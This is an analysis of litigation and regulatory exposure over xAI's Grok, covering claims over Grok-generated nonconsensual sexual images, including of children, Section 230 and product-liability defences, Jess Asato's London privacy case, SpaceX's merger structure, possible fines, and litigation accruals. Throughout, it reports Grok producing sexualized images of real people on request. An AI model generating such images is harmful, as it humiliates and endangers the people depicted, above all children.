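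*Bouck* is also a dismissal-stage decision, so the judge assumed that the claimants' allegations were true. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) adds that the decision doesn't bind other courts and that the appeals court may never endorse it. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the same firm, call the reasoning unprecedented and say that the judge could have reached the same result on narrower grounds.

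Other judges have been cautious. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Delaware judge left several new questions open in the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation case against Google over its AI. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes a broader reluctance to apply Section 230 to generative AI at the dismissal stage. Claimants are therefore more likely than not to overcome a Section 230 defense at that stage, but xAI could raise it again after the evidence has been gathered.

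X Corp.'s liability is even less clear. Because X Corp. is separate from the companies that run Grok, it could argue that it only hosted a picture another company supplied. A court might reject this argument if X Corp. and the other company designed the @Grok account together. The California claimants have avoided the problem for now by not suing X Corp.

Claimants who get past Section 230 can still lose. *Bouck* ended in June, when the judge dismissed it under a federal securities law because the investors had made Meta's own statements central to their claims. That law has nothing to do with Grok's pictures, but if claimants treat the pictures as xAI's own content, xAI could argue that the First Amendment protects the pictures as speech.

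In 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not persuaded by this argument in a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. According to Futurism, the judge said the companies had not explained why words "strung together" by a language model are speech. Most of the mother's claims survived, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, which includes comments from her lawyer. This was another early ruling, and it concerned text. Images could raise different questions, though the First Amendment gives little or no protection to CSAM made from real children's photographs.

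### Grok as a defective product

St. Clair also argues that Grok's design makes it unreasonably dangerous. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective design even if it never intended the injury, and in many states the injured person must show that a safer design was feasible. Claimants have good evidence on that point, since Grok was already refusing requests to undress people in May 2025.

Under this theory, the harm begins when Grok makes the image, whether or not anyone posts it. That matters for the South Carolina woman whose father allegedly used Grok outside X to alter pictures of her. The theory also helps her argue against Section 230 immunity, because she is suing over the tool's design rather than a decision to publish.

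xAI can object that software is a service rather than a product, a point on which American courts disagree. It can also object to the type of injury. Product-liability law developed mainly around physical harm, such as a burn from a faulty heater, and courts may be reluctant to extend it to humiliation and fear. The Character.AI case involved a death, so it doesn't settle this.

xAI may also point to its later safeguards. Asato rejected that kind of answer when she compared Grok to a faulty car in an interview with the Associated Press. Recalling the cars, she said, doesn't undo the damage they have already done (ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026)).

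The Tennessee claimants have a more direct way to win damages. They are suing under Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets people sue over sexual abuse images made of them as children. A successful claimant can choose $150,000 instead of proving the amount of their losses. If a thousand people qualified, the total would be $150 million. But the claimants would have to show that xAI itself broke one of the criminal laws the statute covers, which generally means proving that it acted knowingly.

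In *Bouck*, Meta said that software had reviewed the ads. The judge replied that Meta could not claim ignorance just because it had given the job to a program. Goldman considers this a superficial answer to the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something. xAI would have a better defence if its filters had failed to detect an image than if they had flagged it and no action followed.

The claimants are also relying on federal trafficking law, perhaps partly because Congress exempted some sex-trafficking claims from Section 230 in 2018. But it will be difficult to apply a law about trafficking people to the making of a fake image.

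### Asato's case in London

Asato filed her claim at the High Court on 3 June. After she criticised Grok in January, users made fake images of her in a bikini and a video of her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault", according to Claims Journal's *British Lawmaker Sues Musk's xAI Over Sexualized Grok Images* (2026). She is asking for damages, a formal acknowledgement that what happened was illegal, and an order against further violations. Her lawyer, Ravi Naik, says few cases have tested whether a developer is liable for how it designed its AI.

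Section 230 is American law and doesn't protect SpaceXSI in London. To prove misuse of private information, Asato must first show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The court then weighs her privacy against other people's freedom of expression. Her data protection claim depends on whether SpaceXSI was responsible for how Grok used her personal data and whether that use was lawful.

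SpaceXSI denies liability under both laws in a written defence dated 29 October (Claims Journal, *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit*, 2026). The company says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the chloroform video. It argues that reasonable people would see the images it left up as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so Asato could not reasonably expect privacy in them. On data protection, it argues, among other points, that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts".

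SpaceXSI's defence to the privacy claim is stronger if the picture is absurd than if it is realistic, because an image nobody could mistake for a photograph reveals nothing about Asato's body. But in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), the English Court of Appeal held that information can be private even if it is untrue. SpaceXSI can try to distinguish that case because it concerned claims that readers might have believed. Asato describes the experience as being "digitally stripped", and that injury doesn't depend on whether viewers think the picture is genuine.

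The argument about prompts looks weaker. Canada's privacy commissioner rejected a similar one because the companies had built Grok, hosted it and made money from it. His decision doesn't bind an English judge, but its reasoning would apply equally well in England. Asato also says the company admits pulling images from across the internet and publishing the results from an account it controls. If she describes the defence correctly, SpaceXSI did much more than respond to prompts.

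Asato made clear in July that she wants the court to impose "effective and permanent" technical safeguards, so that nobody can use Grok to make altered pictures of her, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. The company says she isn't entitled to this.

Such an order could be awkward to carry out, because Grok would have to recognise Asato's face in any photograph, which means keeping data about her face indefinitely. Blocking such edits for everyone would avoid this and protect far more people. A judge may worry about ordering a perfect result that no filter can guarantee, although the Dutch court issued a broad ban despite that objection.

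Asato hopes others will join her claim. A win would help them, but English privacy awards are modest by American standards, and each person would normally have to prove her own loss.

### What claimants still have to prove

Each claimant has to show that the picture is of her and that Grok made it. This is fairly easy if the @Grok account posted it under her photograph and she saved a copy. It is much harder if someone made it privately in the app, or in another company's app built on xAI's technology. xAI's records may then be the only proof, and a court can order the company to hand them over if the case gets that far.

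Causation will be harder to prove. xAI will argue that the user's decision caused the harm, and perhaps that a determined abuser would have used another tool. The second argument has some force for users who sought out CSAM, but much less for the thousands of casual users on X, many of whom might never have bothered with a specialist website.

The harm also varies. Jane Doe 4 fears that thousands of explicit images of her will circulate for the rest of her life, while someone else may have found one bikini picture and had it removed the same day. Both may have claims, but a court would not value those claims equally.

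Those differences are the main obstacle to a class action. A judge has to find that the claims share enough questions to justify a single case. Whether Grok's design was defective is one such question, because every claim involves the same tool. But consent, the type of image, the terms each person accepted and the law of their home state all vary. The Tennessee claimants may find this easier, since consent is irrelevant to CSAM, though someone would still have to check that each image met the legal definition. They would also have to find the people shown in the images, many of whom may not know that the images exist.

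## Does owning xAI make SpaceX pay for Grok?

Owning xAI does not by itself make SpaceX liable for Grok. xAI remained a separate company after the acquisition, and under American law a parent is not normally liable for what its subsidiary owes. Someone suing SpaceX would have to show that SpaceX itself did something wrong, or persuade a court to disregard the separation. Regulators in Britain and the EU face fewer obstacles because their laws can take a whole corporate group into account. The maximum fine under the UK's Online Safety Act would be about $320 million if based on the AI business's 2025 revenue, and about $1.9 billion if based on all of SpaceX's. SpaceX's shareholders would bear the cost of a fine or judgment against xAI even if the parent company owed nothing.

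### How the merger worked

In a reverse triangular merger, the buyer creates an empty company that merges into the target and disappears. The target becomes the buyer's subsidiary.

TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* reconstructs the deal from company filings in Nevada and press reports:

1. SpaceX set up an empty company in Nevada.
2. That company merged into X.AI Holdings Corp., which sat above the companies that run Grok and X. Its shareholders received SpaceX shares in exchange for their own.
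3. X.AI Holdings Corp., by then a subsidiary of SpaceX, probably merged into a second new Nevada company, an LLC, which took its place.

The third step was the blog's inference, but it was almost certainly right, because SpaceX later gave the holding company's name as X.AI Holdings LLC in its prospectus.

Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, and eligible staff could instead take $75.46 in cash for each xAI share. Dividing $75.46 by 0.1433 gives about $526.59, so that widely reported figure was the value of a SpaceX share, not an xAI share.

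US tax authorities normally disregard an LLC with a single owner for income tax purposes, so they would treat its assets as SpaceX's own. This tax treatment has no bearing on lawsuits, because the LLC is still separate from its owner for debts and legal claims.

Old claims also survived the second merger. Under Nevada law, the company that survives a merger takes on the obligations of the one that disappears. Ashley St. Clair, who sued X.AI Holdings Corp. in January, can therefore pursue the surviving LLC. The companies that run Grok and X were lower in the corporate structure, so they still owe whatever they owed before.

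### What the structure protects

Three days after Musk announced the deal, Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* reported that xAI would keep its own debts, contracts and legal liabilities, citing people familiar with the deal. Reuters wrote near the top of the story that this protects SpaceX from "any legal liability" from xAI, which overstates the protection. Further down, it wrote more cautiously that the structure was "helping to insulate" SpaceX from investigations and lawsuits.

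Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer at Hughes Hubbard & Reed, more cautiously told Reuters that when the target becomes a subsidiary, "no prior liabilities of the target necessarily become liabilities of the parent". His firm repeats the remark in *Gary Simon Discusses with Reuters Triangular Merger of SpaceX and xAI*. This is a much weaker claim than saying that liabilities cannot pass to the parent. It also covers only prior liabilities, which would include those from the January images but not those from anything SpaceX has done since it took over.

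The separation was at least as useful for xAI's debts, because it meant the purchase didn't oblige xAI to repay its lenders early. X had brought about $12 billion of debt into the group, and Reuters reported that the group had since borrowed at least $5 billion more.

The merger gave SpaceX less protection under its own credit line. According to the prospectus, the purchase put SpaceX in technical default on that credit line because its new subsidiaries had so much debt. SpaceX got a waiver from its banks on 2 March and completed a refinancing the same day, with a bridge loan in its own name. If that loan replaced xAI's and X's old debts, as seems likely, SpaceX voluntarily took on debt that the merger had kept separate. It could also choose to take on a court judgment against those subsidiaries.

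### SpaceX's own conduct

The simplest way to make a parent company pay is to show that it broke the law itself. SpaceX didn't own xAI during the January surge, although it had agreed in July 2025 to invest $2 billion, probably for less than 5% of the company. A small shareholder isn't liable for a company's products. That reasoning doesn't cover the period since SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February, which includes the sexual deepfakes that journalists found on Grok's website in June.

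The leading American case is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), about a polluted chemical plant in Michigan. The Supreme Court held that a parent company is not liable just because it controls a subsidiary, but can be liable if it runs the polluting operation itself. The Court presumed that people who hold jobs at both companies act for the subsidiary when they manage its business. It sent the case back to the lower courts partly because one man who had helped manage the plant's environmental affairs worked only for the parent.

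That presumption helps SpaceX. Musk was running both companies when they merged, so if he decided this spring how permissive Grok Imagine should be, a court would probably start by assuming that he did so on xAI's behalf. Evidence that SpaceX staff with no job at xAI were setting Grok's filters, or that SpaceX's board had refused to pay for better ones, would be much more useful to a claimant, but no such evidence is public.

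*Bestfoods* interpreted a federal pollution law, so it doesn't bind an Oregon judge interpreting Oregon's consumer-protection law. But the Court drew on general principles of corporate law that state courts largely share. Oregon and Virginia, which have named SpaceX as a defendant, will probably need to connect the company to particular statements or decisions.

### Disregarding the separate companies

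A court can also ignore the boundary between a parent and its subsidiary, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. American courts often apply the law of the state where the subsidiary was formed, which for the main Grok and X companies is Nevada. To reach a corporation's owner there, a claimant has to prove three things:

- The owner influences and governs the corporation.
- The two are so united in interest and ownership that they are inseparable.
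- Treating them as separate would sanction fraud or promote "manifest injustice".

Nevada has a similar rule for LLCs.

The first condition is easily met, since SpaceX owns all of xAI. To argue the second, claimants could quote the prospectus, which calls xAI "an integral pillar of our vertically integrated company". But many parent companies describe their subsidiaries this way, and courts look for more, such as mixed bank accounts, missing records, or a parent that takes money out of the subsidiary whenever it likes.

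The third condition is probably the hardest to meet, because a claimant who can collect from the subsidiary has suffered no injustice from its separation from SpaceX. Grok's developers do have assets. At the end of 2025, X.AI Corp. had subsidiaries that were building and equipping its data centres. Unless SpaceX has since moved those companies, a claimant who wins a judgment against X.AI Corp. could try to collect from its stake in them, though secured lenders would be paid first.

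The AI business also loses billions of dollars a year and depends on outside money. If SpaceX moved the valuable assets out and left Grok's developers unable to pay claims, a claimant would have a much better argument that SpaceX should pay. Creditors could also ask a court to reverse the transfers. There is no public sign that SpaceX has moved assets in this way.

### Moving the business into SpaceX

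SpaceX would lose the protection if it merged Grok's companies into itself. It would then owe everything they owed, including damages for pictures that Grok made before the takeover.

Buying only the assets would be less risky. A company that buys another's assets doesn't usually take on its liabilities, but American courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to assume them, the sale was really a merger, the buyer merely continues the old business, or the purpose of the sale was to escape creditors. Transferring Grok from one Musk company to its parent, with the same managers and the same product, would give plaintiffs grounds to argue that several of these exceptions apply.

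Musk's statement in May that xAI would stop being a separate company sounded like a plan to make it part of SpaceX. After the July renaming, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, described X as "a Product by SpaceXAI, a division of SpaceX", according to Social Media Today. Legally, a division is part of the company that owns it, so if Grok's developer had really become one, anyone with a claim against it would have a claim against SpaceX.

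The court papers suggest that SpaceX and its subsidiaries are still legally separate, since SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC is defending Jess Asato's claim in its own name and Oregon sued the subsidiaries separately from SpaceX. The October announcement was only about the name. A company keeps its debts when it changes its name, and the change doesn't transfer them to its parent.

So the separation seems to have lasted through both renamings, at least for the companies that run Grok and X. SpaceX may have rearranged the holding companies above them without making that obvious. Bier's label seems to be a joke about the rebranding and would be weak evidence in court. Still, SpaceX is making its lawyers' job harder by putting its name on a business they will want to describe as separate.

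### Laws that look at the whole group

Regulators in Britain and the EU don't always need to pierce the corporate veil. Under each law, the company that has to pay the fine may not be the one whose revenue sets the maximum. A regulator might fine only X's Irish company, XIUC, but use SpaceX's revenue to calculate the maximum.

#### Online Safety Act

Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its "qualifying worldwide revenue", whichever is greater. For a single provider, that means revenue connected with the services the Act regulates, so Ofcom would exclude revenue from rockets and satellite internet. XIUC's own qualifying revenue could be well below X's total, since X Corp. runs the platform in the United States.

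The Act also lets Ofcom hold a parent company jointly responsible for a subsidiary's breach, in which case the maximum penalty depends on the group's qualifying revenue. This is the clearest legal way to make SpaceX liable for Grok. Ofcom would first have to notify SpaceX and let it respond, and so far Ofcom has named only XIUC.

#### Digital Services Act

The 6% limit applies to the worldwide turnover of the platform's "provider", and it isn't settled how far up the ownership chain the term extends. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that the Commission was considering treating Musk himself as X's provider and counting revenue from other companies he controlled, including SpaceX. That was a bold idea when SpaceX owned no part of X. Now that SpaceX owns all of it, the Commission could make the more ordinary argument that a parent company's revenue counts along with its subsidiary's.

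#### GDPR

The GDPR is the clearest law on whose revenue determines the maximum fine. The maximum is €20 million or 4% of the worldwide turnover of the "undertaking", whichever is higher. The term comes from EU competition law, where it means a whole economic unit, however many companies it contains. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *ILVA* (2025) that the maximum should be based on the turnover of that whole unit.

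In Ireland's inquiry, the 4% limit applies to breaches of the general principles and of the rule requiring a lawful basis (Articles 5 and 6). For failures to build in data protection or assess the risks beforehand (Articles 25 and 35), the limit is €10 million or 2%.

#### The problem of timing

SpaceX has a good argument against all this for the January images, because it hadn't yet bought xAI. In *YKK v Commission* (2014), the Court of Justice considered a company that had broken competition rules before another company bought it. The Court held that the maximum fine for the period before the purchase depended on the acquired company's own turnover. X could ask for the same treatment under the GDPR or the Digital Services Act.

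The regulators could answer that Musk controlled SpaceX, xAI and X throughout, so all three already belonged to one economic unit. They could also argue that some breaches continued after 2 February. Canada's privacy commissioner found that X Corp. didn't update its privacy assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March. If XIUC was equally late, its breach would have continued into SpaceX's ownership.

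### How large could the fines be?

SpaceX doesn't publish X's revenue separately. The closest figure in the prospectus is advertising revenue, which was $1.84 billion in 2025 and excludes X's subscriptions and data licences. The AI segment's revenue of $3.20 billion is higher than X's total because it also includes Grok subscriptions and fees from developers. The whole group had revenue of $18.67 billion.

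| Maximum fine | On X's advertising revenue | On the AI segment's revenue | On all of SpaceX's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act, 10% | $184 million | $320 million | $1,867 million |
| Digital Services Act, 6% | $111 million | $192 million | $1,120 million |
| GDPR, 4% | $74 million | $128 million | $747 million |
| All three | $369 million | $640 million | $3,735 million |

These figures are maximum fines, not forecasts. The last column assumes that each regulator could count all revenue from rockets and Starlink, which is especially doubtful under the Online Safety Act. The bottom row also assumes that three regulators each find a breach and impose the maximum. It excludes the Information Commissioner's Office, which can fine up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover under Britain's version of the GDPR.

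The maximum fines are also rising with SpaceX's revenue. Regulators generally use the last full financial year before their decision, so the maximum for a fine in 2027 would depend on 2026 revenue. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reports that the AI business took in $2.56 billion in the second quarter, four-fifths of its total for all of 2025. In August, analysts expected SpaceX's 2026 revenue to reach $45.9 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). At that revenue, the three maximums would be about $4.6 billion, $2.8 billion and $1.8 billion.

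Some of the growth probably comes from renting computing power to Anthropic. That rental income is unrelated to pictures on X, but it would still count towards turnover under the GDPR if the regulator treated SpaceX as a single undertaking. SpaceX warned investors that fines "increasingly may be calculated based on global revenue".

### A loss without a liability

Suppose a court orders X.AI Corp. to pay $500 million and SpaceX owes nothing. Because SpaceX owns all of X.AI Corp., its investment would still lose about $500 million in value, before tax, and its group accounts would show the loss. SpaceX expected to have about 13.1 billion shares after its stock market listing, so the judgment would cost shareholders about 4 cents a share, compared with an offer price of $135.

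Musk would bear more than 40% of the loss through his own shares. Other investors, including people who bought in June for the rocket business, would bear most of the rest. Before February, only xAI's shareholders would have borne the loss, so the merger spread the cost of Grok's past conduct across a much larger group.

SpaceX's group accounts already include a $354 million accrual for probable litigation losses, which the company disclosed in August (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026).

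The liability shield limits how much shareholders can lose. If claims against xAI exceeded what xAI was worth, SpaceX could let xAI go bankrupt and keep the rockets and Starlink. That would be an extraordinary step for a business that SpaceX valued at $250 billion in February. If xAI couldn't cover a claim of a few hundred million dollars, SpaceX would almost certainly provide the money.

The same is probably true of a foreign fine. American courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties, so Ofcom would find it hard to collect from SpaceX in Texas. But SpaceX sells Starlink in Britain and across much of Europe, so it would have good commercial reasons to pay.

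### What regulators have actually charged

Ofcom's early fines under the Online Safety Act were small by comparison. In late 2025 it fined Itai Tech, which ran a "nudification" site, £50,000 for failing to use proper age checks, and the pornography company AVS Group £1 million. Those are small businesses, so the amounts are a poor guide to what Ofcom would fine X, but they show that it doesn't treat £18 million as a starting point.

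Ireland's fines have ranged much more widely. In 2020 its Data Protection Commission fined Twitter (now X) €450,000 over its handling of a data breach. In 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, the largest GDPR fine at the time. That was only about 1.1% of Meta's revenue in the previous year, or a little over a quarter of the maximum. The same percentage of 2025 revenue would be about $36 million for the AI segment and $208 million for SpaceX as a whole.

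The European Commission's €120 million (about $140 million) transparency fine on X in December 2025 may have been close to the limit, which is 6% of annual revenue. The AI segment's revenue in 2024, the relevant year, was $2.62 billion, and 6% of that is $157 million. If the Commission could count only X's own revenue, the fine was already about nine-tenths of the maximum, for a less serious matter than sexual images of children. A much larger fine over Grok would probably require the Commission to count SpaceX's revenue too.

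## What did SpaceX tell investors about Grok, and how much has it set aside?

SpaceX warned investors before its stock market listing that Grok's less restricted modes could produce sexual images of people without their consent. It also disclosed investigations and lawsuits over such images, including images of children. It had recorded $530 million in probable litigation losses at the end of 2025, and it reported $354 million on 4 August 2026. Both figures cover all its litigation, not just cases about Grok, and the first probably consists mostly of older disputes about Twitter and X. SpaceX does not appear to have published an estimate of what Grok's images will cost it.

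### The warnings in the prospectus

SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus, is dated 20 May. The amended version of 3 June has more than thirty pages of risk factors, which include Grok, failed launches and solar storms.

SpaceX singled out two features, Spicy mode for images and "Unhinged" mode for voice. It said they give users more flexibility and control but carry "heightened risks", including explicit content and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". The modes could lead to investigations, lawsuits and a backlash from advertisers, and could limit where SpaceX can offer its products. New laws might also force the company to change or drop the modes.

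Oregon and Virginia could quote this passage because in it SpaceX warns investors about a danger that the states say consumers were not told enough about. But SpaceX published it months after the surge, so it proves little about what xAI knew in December 2025. It would be better evidence in a dispute over anything Grok has done since.

SpaceX told investors that regulators and law enforcement authorities in the United States and abroad were already investigating allegations that people had used its AI products to make explicit images without consent, or content "representing children in sexualized contexts". It also disclosed proposed class actions and said that more lawsuits might follow.

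SpaceX gave two examples of official inquiries, Ireland's data protection case and the Federal Trade Commission's questions about companion chatbots. Neither is about the image scandal. Nearby, SpaceX cited Britain's Online Safety Act as an example of a demanding law, but didn't mention there that Ofcom was investigating X under that law.

SpaceX warned that such inquiries could lead to sanctions, including "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". It did not name the markets. It may have meant Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, which had blocked Grok in January, but the warning also covers inquiries into X, which Brazil blocked for more than a month in 2024.

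SpaceX told investors that Apple and Google could suspend or remove its apps if it broke their rules, including those on content. Describing removal only as a possibility was accurate, since neither company is known to have removed Grok or X over the images. But SpaceX did not mention in this passage that Apple had reportedly threatened to remove Grok, which would have helped investors judge how real the risk was.

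SpaceX also warned investors that Brazil or another country could again act against its other businesses over X's conduct. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's Brazilian financial assets over alleged violations of the law by X. SpaceX did not own X at the time, and the link between them was Musk. The legal separation between SpaceX and its subsidiaries offers much less protection where judges are prepared to disregard it.

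SpaceX also told investors that it relies on Section 230 and the Digital Services Act for protection when "linking, caching, ranking, recommending and hosting". All five are things a platform does with other people's material, and the list does not include generating images. The list only gives examples, however, so SpaceX has not conceded that these laws don't protect image generation.

### Why companies publish such warnings

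American securities rules require a company that sells shares to the public to describe the investment's main risks. If the prospectus misstates or leaves out something important, investors who lose money can sue, generally without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to disclose too much rather than too little.

The warnings also help SpaceX defend itself against investors' lawsuits. If SpaceX predicted rapid growth in Grok subscriptions and its shares fell after a regulator restricted Grok, an investor might claim that the prediction was misleading. SpaceX could answer that it had warned about this kind of restriction, and judges often accept that defence if the warning was specific enough.

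A 1995 law gives companies further protection for forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings. The law excludes initial public offerings, so SpaceX could not rely on it for the prospectus. SpaceX can rely on it for later quarterly reports, and invokes it by name in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter.

SpaceX did not say how likely it was to lose access to an app store or a market. Its risk factors describe what could happen, so investors can't tell from a warning whether SpaceX expects the event, or from the warning's length how large the danger is.

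A company can still face a lawsuit from investors if it warns that something "could" happen when it already has. In 2023, a federal appeals court in California let Facebook's investors pursue such a claim. Facebook had described misuse of its users' data as a possibility when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

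That ruling may explain some of SpaceX's awkward wording. The company wrote that it "could *continue* to be subjected to claims", and that lost access to markets "has occurred in the past". In the third-quarter report, by contrast, it said that discussing a risk "is not an indication that any such risks have occurred". A general sentence like that would probably not protect a company that knew a particular risk had already occurred.

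In a separate dispute, a shareholder group questioned in June whether SpaceX had disclosed enough about xAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026).

### When a company has to record a loss

The accounts follow a different rule from the risk factors. Under ASC 450, the American accounting standard on contingencies, a company accounts for a lawsuit according to how likely it is to lose money and whether it can estimate how much.

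| Likelihood of a loss | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Probable, with an amount it can reasonably estimate | Records an accrual, which reduces its profit immediately |
| Probable, but with no amount it can reasonably estimate | Describes the matter in the notes to its accounts |
| Reasonably possible, meaning less than likely but more than remote | Describes the matter and estimates the loss, or states that it cannot |
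| Remote | Usually nothing |

Suppose SpaceX thinks it will probably have to pay between $20 million and $100 million to end a lawsuit, and no figure in that range looks more likely than another. The standard requires it to accrue the lowest amount, $20 million, and to disclose that it might lose up to $80 million more, if that is reasonably possible. If it later pays $70 million, it records the other $50 million as a loss then.

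A company's losses can exceed its accrual. The accrual can start from the low end of a range of possible losses, and it leaves out every case in which the company thinks it will probably win or can't yet estimate its loss. SpaceX warned that it might lose more than it had estimated and that the excess could be material.

A company can also accrue money for a claim without admitting liability. It may expect to settle a claim it considers baseless because a trial would cost more, or expect to lose before a particular judge it believes is wrong. X, for example, is appealing against a patent verdict that it presumably had to consider when it calculated the accrual.

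Here, "set aside" means that SpaceX has recorded a liability for the amount it expects to pay, not necessarily that it has put that much cash in a separate account. Profit falls when SpaceX records the liability, and the company pays the cash later.

The accrual may also exclude the cost of defending the cases, since SpaceX's note refers only to "litigation losses". Another company, which describes the same test in *Note 11. Contingencies* (edgar.tools, 2025), records legal fees as an expense when it incurs them.

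The litigation figure depends on judgment, including lawyers' advice to the accountants about how cases are going, which outsiders can't see. SpaceX also told investors that it had found deficiencies in its internal controls over financial reporting, had not finished testing those controls, and could not rule out a material weakness. This is fairly common in a company preparing to list and doesn't show that the litigation figure is wrong, but it is a reason not to treat the figure as precise.

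### What the $530 million covers

SpaceX gave a single total of $530 million for 31 December 2025, with no breakdown by case. It covers xAI and X as well, because the restated accounts include them. The note containing the total describes these significant disputes:

| Dispute | Subject | Amount stated |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | X's breaches of EU transparency rules | €120 million fine |
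| Vidstream | Patents on video sharing | $105 million in damages and $67 million in interest |
| Music publishers | Music that users posted on Twitter | None |
| SDBN, a Dutch foundation | Personal data and Twitter's MoPub advertising exchange | €250 to €2,500 each for 11 million people |
| SOMI, another Dutch foundation | Data breaches, targeted advertising and hate speech | To be assessed later, for about 7.8 million users |
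| Search and Share Technologies | Patents on features of X | None |
| *Jane Doe*, *Jane Doe 1* and Baltimore | Grok's sexualized images | None |

Only the first two had produced a decision with a definite sum by the end of 2025. The fine was about $140 million and the patent award was $172 million, for a total of about $312 million. If SpaceX accrued both in full, they would make up nearly three-fifths of the total it set aside. SpaceX has not said that it did, and it is contesting both. Neither concerns Grok's images.

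The date also makes Grok less likely to be the main explanation. On 31 December the surge had barely begun, and most of the images the researchers later counted did not yet exist. The first lawsuits over the images came in January.

The accrual could still include some money for Grok. Accountants can use what they learn after year-end to value a loss the company had already suffered by then. SpaceX finished the note after Baltimore sued on 24 March, so it knew about the early lawsuits, and some people may have claims over pictures that Grok made in 2025. But those cases were only weeks or months old, and no court had ruled on their merits. SpaceX said it would defend itself "vigorously" and that it could not estimate a possible loss for matters outside the accrual. So the share for Grok's images was probably small, and it may have been zero.

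Some reports linked the $530 million to Grok. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* said the money was set aside "in part" for complaints that Grok had made sexualized images, and Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk* made much the same connection. The words "in part" keep these reports from being plainly wrong, but SpaceX did not say that any of the money was for Grok, so it is a mistake to call the whole amount a Grok reserve.

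SpaceX describes the Grok lawsuits at the end of its list and gives the total in the next paragraph, so a reader who starts there could easily mistake the total for money meant for those lawsuits.

The note also doesn't show how many Grok cases there were. It names three lawsuits as examples but leaves out Ashley St. Clair's, which was already under way, and the European Commission's investigation of Grok, although it describes the Commission's older case in detail. SpaceX disclosed investigations over the images in general terms among the risk factors, but an investor who read only the note would have missed them.

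SpaceX says the Commission imposed the €120 million fine in the older European case on XIUC (X's Irish company), X, xAI and Musk personally. All four challenged it in the EU's General Court on 16 February. Because the Commission has already fined others besides the Irish company, it is easier to imagine a Grok decision that does the same.

### The fall to $354 million

SpaceX published its first quarterly report as a listed company on 4 August. MLex quoted the company as describing the accrual in the same terms as before, as covering losses "that are probable and reasonably estimable". The accrual was now $354 million, down by a third from $530 million at the end of 2025.

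SpaceX does not appear to have explained the change. It may have paid some claims, settled others for less than it had expected, or decided that a loss had become smaller or less likely. One slight clue is that its balance sheet listed part of the $530 million under current liabilities, which normally fall due within a year. SpaceX therefore probably expected to pay some of the money during 2026.

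The fall is very close in size to the $172 million patent award. If X had paid Vidstream, or had reason to think the award would not survive the appeal, that alone could explain nearly all of the fall. But the match may be a coincidence, since both sides' appeals were still pending when SpaceX amended its prospectus in June, and several smaller changes could add up to the same amount.

Investors also can't tell from the fall whether the risk from Grok has shrunk. The $354 million is the balance after SpaceX subtracted payments, lowered some estimates and added any new losses. The total could still have fallen as it did if SpaceX had accrued $50 million for Grok between January and June and removed $226 million for other cases.

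The August total had the same wide scope, covering disputes that include content moderation in Europe and the United States, privacy, patents and Grok's sexualized deepfakes (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*). The list of cases had also grown since the end of 2025. In April the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sued over the gas turbines that power one of xAI's data centres. Any amount set aside for that lawsuit would go into the same total.

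SpaceX filed its next report in October, covering July through September. Its updates on legal proceedings and risk factors together took up less than a page, and it referred investors to the August report and the final prospectus for the risks themselves. Press coverage focused on revenue and profit, and $354 million appears to be the latest accrual anyone has reported.

Even a detailed update in October would not have covered the lawsuits by Oregon, Virginia and New Mexico. SpaceX's annual report for 2026, due early next year, should contain the first full accounts that cover them. It may still include no accrual for these lawsuits, because SpaceX would first have to conclude that a loss is probable and be able to estimate the amount.

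### How large are these sums for SpaceX?

Both accruals are small relative to the company as a whole. The $530 million equalled 2.8% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue and 2.1% of the $24.7 billion in cash it held at the end of the year.

The accrual was smaller by the middle of 2026. SpaceX's second-quarter revenue was $7.8 billion, up from $4.1 billion a year earlier, according to its earnings call transcript (SpaceX, 2026), so the $354 million accrual equaled about four days of revenue. The broker XTB put SpaceX's cash and investments at $100 billion at the end of June, after the stock market listing. The accrual was about a third of one percent of that amount.

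SpaceX was still losing money; Fortune (2026) reported a loss of $541 million in the second quarter alone. An unexpected legal loss of a few hundred million dollars would therefore have noticeably worsened one quarter's result, even though the company could easily have paid it.

SpaceX's third-quarter revenue was 161% higher than a year earlier, according to ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026). Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported AI revenue of $7.6 billion, nearly three times the previous quarter's. SpaceX held $51.3 billion in cash on 30 September. XTB's figure of $100 billion also includes investments, so the two aren't directly comparable.

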